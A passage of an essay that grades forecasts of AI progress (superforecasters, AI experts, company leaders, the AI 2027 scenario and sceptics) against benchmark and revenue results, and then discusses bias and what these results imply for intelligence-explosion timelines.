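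| Users of the website Metaculus | 2022 | 2037 | 15 |
| Users of the website Metaculus | 2023 | 2033 | 10 |

The Metaculus figures, which concern "truly general AI", come from *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It campaign site. Both groups moved their dates much closer after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, which people merely repeating a fashionable interval would not have done. They may have overreacted to one impressive product, though, and the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were back at 24 years in 2026, inside Armstrong and Sotala's range. Kurzweil is a rare exception because he has kept his date for human-level AI at 2029.

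### Recent forecasts against results

The best-documented test of recent forecasts is a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about technology and global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on difficult tests.

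| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters had given it | Chance AI experts had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

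A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If each of these four questions is treated as yes-or-no, the superforecasters' probabilities have an average score of 0.82 and the AI experts' 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

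The superforecasters and experts did not underestimate every technology, since both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group did better individually than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. On SWE-bench Verified they were too optimistic, expecting 88% when the best score was 81%. AI companies earned about twice as much as respondents had predicted, which was the survey's largest error.

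Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored forecasts from the 18 months up to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks people would have forecast well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

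His own forecasts were among the more optimistic on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and some were still much too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it passed 32% in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

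Todd's conclusion is probably right, but scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes it look stronger than it is. By October 2026, AI could already have passed a forecast for December, proving it too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. For example, Todd thinks his forecast that leading AI companies would have annual revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but nobody could mark it wrong in October. This problem doesn't affect the FrontierMath result, because no score in the last three months of the year could make the forecast of 32% correct.

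### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than nearly all of these forecasts, and faster than has occurred so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its figures with what had happened by the end of 2025 and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%.

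The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than a leading company's in the scenario. The estimated pace is 58–66% when averaged over types of prediction and 75% when averaged over individual predictions.

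In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, by the same arithmetic, it would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slightly later dates than this arithmetic suggests, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

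These calculations assume that progress will keep the same pace relative to the scenario, although the scenario has the most dramatic part beginning only in 2027. The most important prediction for an intelligence explosion is how much AI speeds up AI research, and in February the estimated speed-up was well behind the scenario. When a critic raised this in a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors replied that nobody can observe the speed-up directly. The grade was low mostly because the group had changed its estimate of how much AI had been helping in April 2025, when the scenario began.

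By November, the group had calculated from METR's study that the same quantity was five months ahead of the scenario. Research may really have sped up that much in nine months, but a quantity that can go from far behind to well ahead when new estimates arrive is a poor basis for precise dates.

### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics' forecasts, like enthusiasts', should count only if they named an outcome and a date. Fewer of the sceptics' claims meet that standard. For example, the claim that language models will never understand the world has no deadline, so nothing that happens by 2030 can prove it true, and its defenders can usually dispute any apparent counterexample.

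The low probabilities from the 2022 tournament do qualify, and they scored badly. Researchers' median forecast of 2054 for a famous mathematical problem also scored badly. Todd also recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025. Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", but was proved wrong in little more than a year.

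Sceptics have been right about several of the boldest promises. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The ledger marks four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021;
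- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025;
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Five predictions chosen for their prominence cannot give a reliable success rate. The verdict on Altman's prediction is also debatable, because Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it "fairly accurate" that coding AI worked more like an employee in 2025, which is close to what he had predicted. But Musk's prediction clearly failed.

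The sceptics have been most accurate about how quickly AI would affect the economy, and less accurate about how quickly it would improve. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and national statistics have shown none that anyone can clearly attribute to AI.

Several of their most important predictions are still open. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and 20.5% by 2050. AI experts gave 9% for 2030. If he does so by 2030, the superforecasters' Brier score on that question will be 0.98, close to the worst possible. If he doesn't, their score will be almost perfect and the experts' will be nearly as good, at 0.01. The 2030 question would therefore tell us much about which group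 understood AI better only if he affirms that AGI exists.

### Incentives, selection and shared evidence

Company leaders have a reason to predict rapid progress, since they need investors to pay for data centres. They also see unreleased models before anyone else, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* counts as their main advantage. Their past forecasts have been somewhat too early, which suggests moving their predicted dates slightly later rather than ignoring them.

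Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join companies investing heavily in them. A company can therefore be full of people who sincerely expect AGI soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same concern about surveys of AI researchers, since people rarely enter a field they expect to fail.

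Correcting for this bias can also go wrong. Lifland recalls that in 2021, when his median was 2060, he discounted short timelines because people who worry about AI tend to expect it soon. Those people may well have been a biased group, but his correction left him further from his present view than they were.

The AI Futures Project has its own interest in early dates, because they strengthen the case for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development, which Lifland and colleagues use their November forecast to make. To its credit, the group adopted later dates in 2025 when the evidence supported them, though newspapers presented the change as an embarrassment. It also publishes its models and grades its own predictions.

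Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned the title by predicting events over months or a few years, often in areas where things usually stay the same. A habit of expecting little change may have hurt their forecasts about AI, where benchmark scores have often gone from nearly zero to nearly perfect within two years.

Agreement between forecasters is weaker confirmation when they rely on the same evidence. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods depend on recent data from Anthropic, METR's study or both. If AI had caused 20% of the acceleration at Anthropic, instead of the 80% that METR guessed, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2 rather than 1.7, and several of the group's dates would move later together. Any other group that shortened its forecasts because of METR's study would also have to move its dates later.

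Independent experts also disagree more than the medians suggest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it at most 30%. Many well-informed people therefore expected the mathematical breakthroughs, even though the median researcher did not.

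### Benchmark forecasts and a singularity

People who forecast AI benchmarks accurately may not be right about a singularity. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped to use short-term accuracy to identify whose long-term views to trust most. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and the probabilities they gave for various disasters by 2100. This does not show that accuracy is irrelevant, because the settled questions covered many subjects and the differences in skill were small.

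A good forecast of FrontierMath scores shows that the forecaster understood how fast AI was improving at problems with checkable answers. Whether AI research will speed itself up depends on other things, such as how fast ideas get harder to find and how much progress depends on computing power for experiments. A forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about both. *AI 2027* has the same problem, since almost all the predictions its authors have graded are about the period before its takeoff begins.

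Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI should still move their dates earlier. Many people expected slow progress because they thought mathematics or long programming tasks would require some missing insight, and AI did these things without one. They have lost one reason for their late dates, though they may have others. The experts who expected a famous mathematical problem to take until 2054 would find it hard to defend a date for AGI based on the same view of AI's limits.

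Extending the current trend, the method with the best record in the tournament, works as long as the trend continues, but an intelligence explosion would break it. Extrapolation would correctly predict steady progress year after year until the explosion began, then fail when a forecast mattered most. To predict such a break, forecasters need a model of what causes it, and the AI Futures Project's model failed to predict the size of the latest acceleration three months in advance.

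Some open forecasts have deadlines soon enough to test those models. Anthropic's date for powerful AI is early 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects SAR by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher three months later. If all three dates pass and companies still depend on their human researchers, the people who expect the transition this decade will have predicted it too early, as Simon and Minsky did, though perhaps by a much smaller margin.
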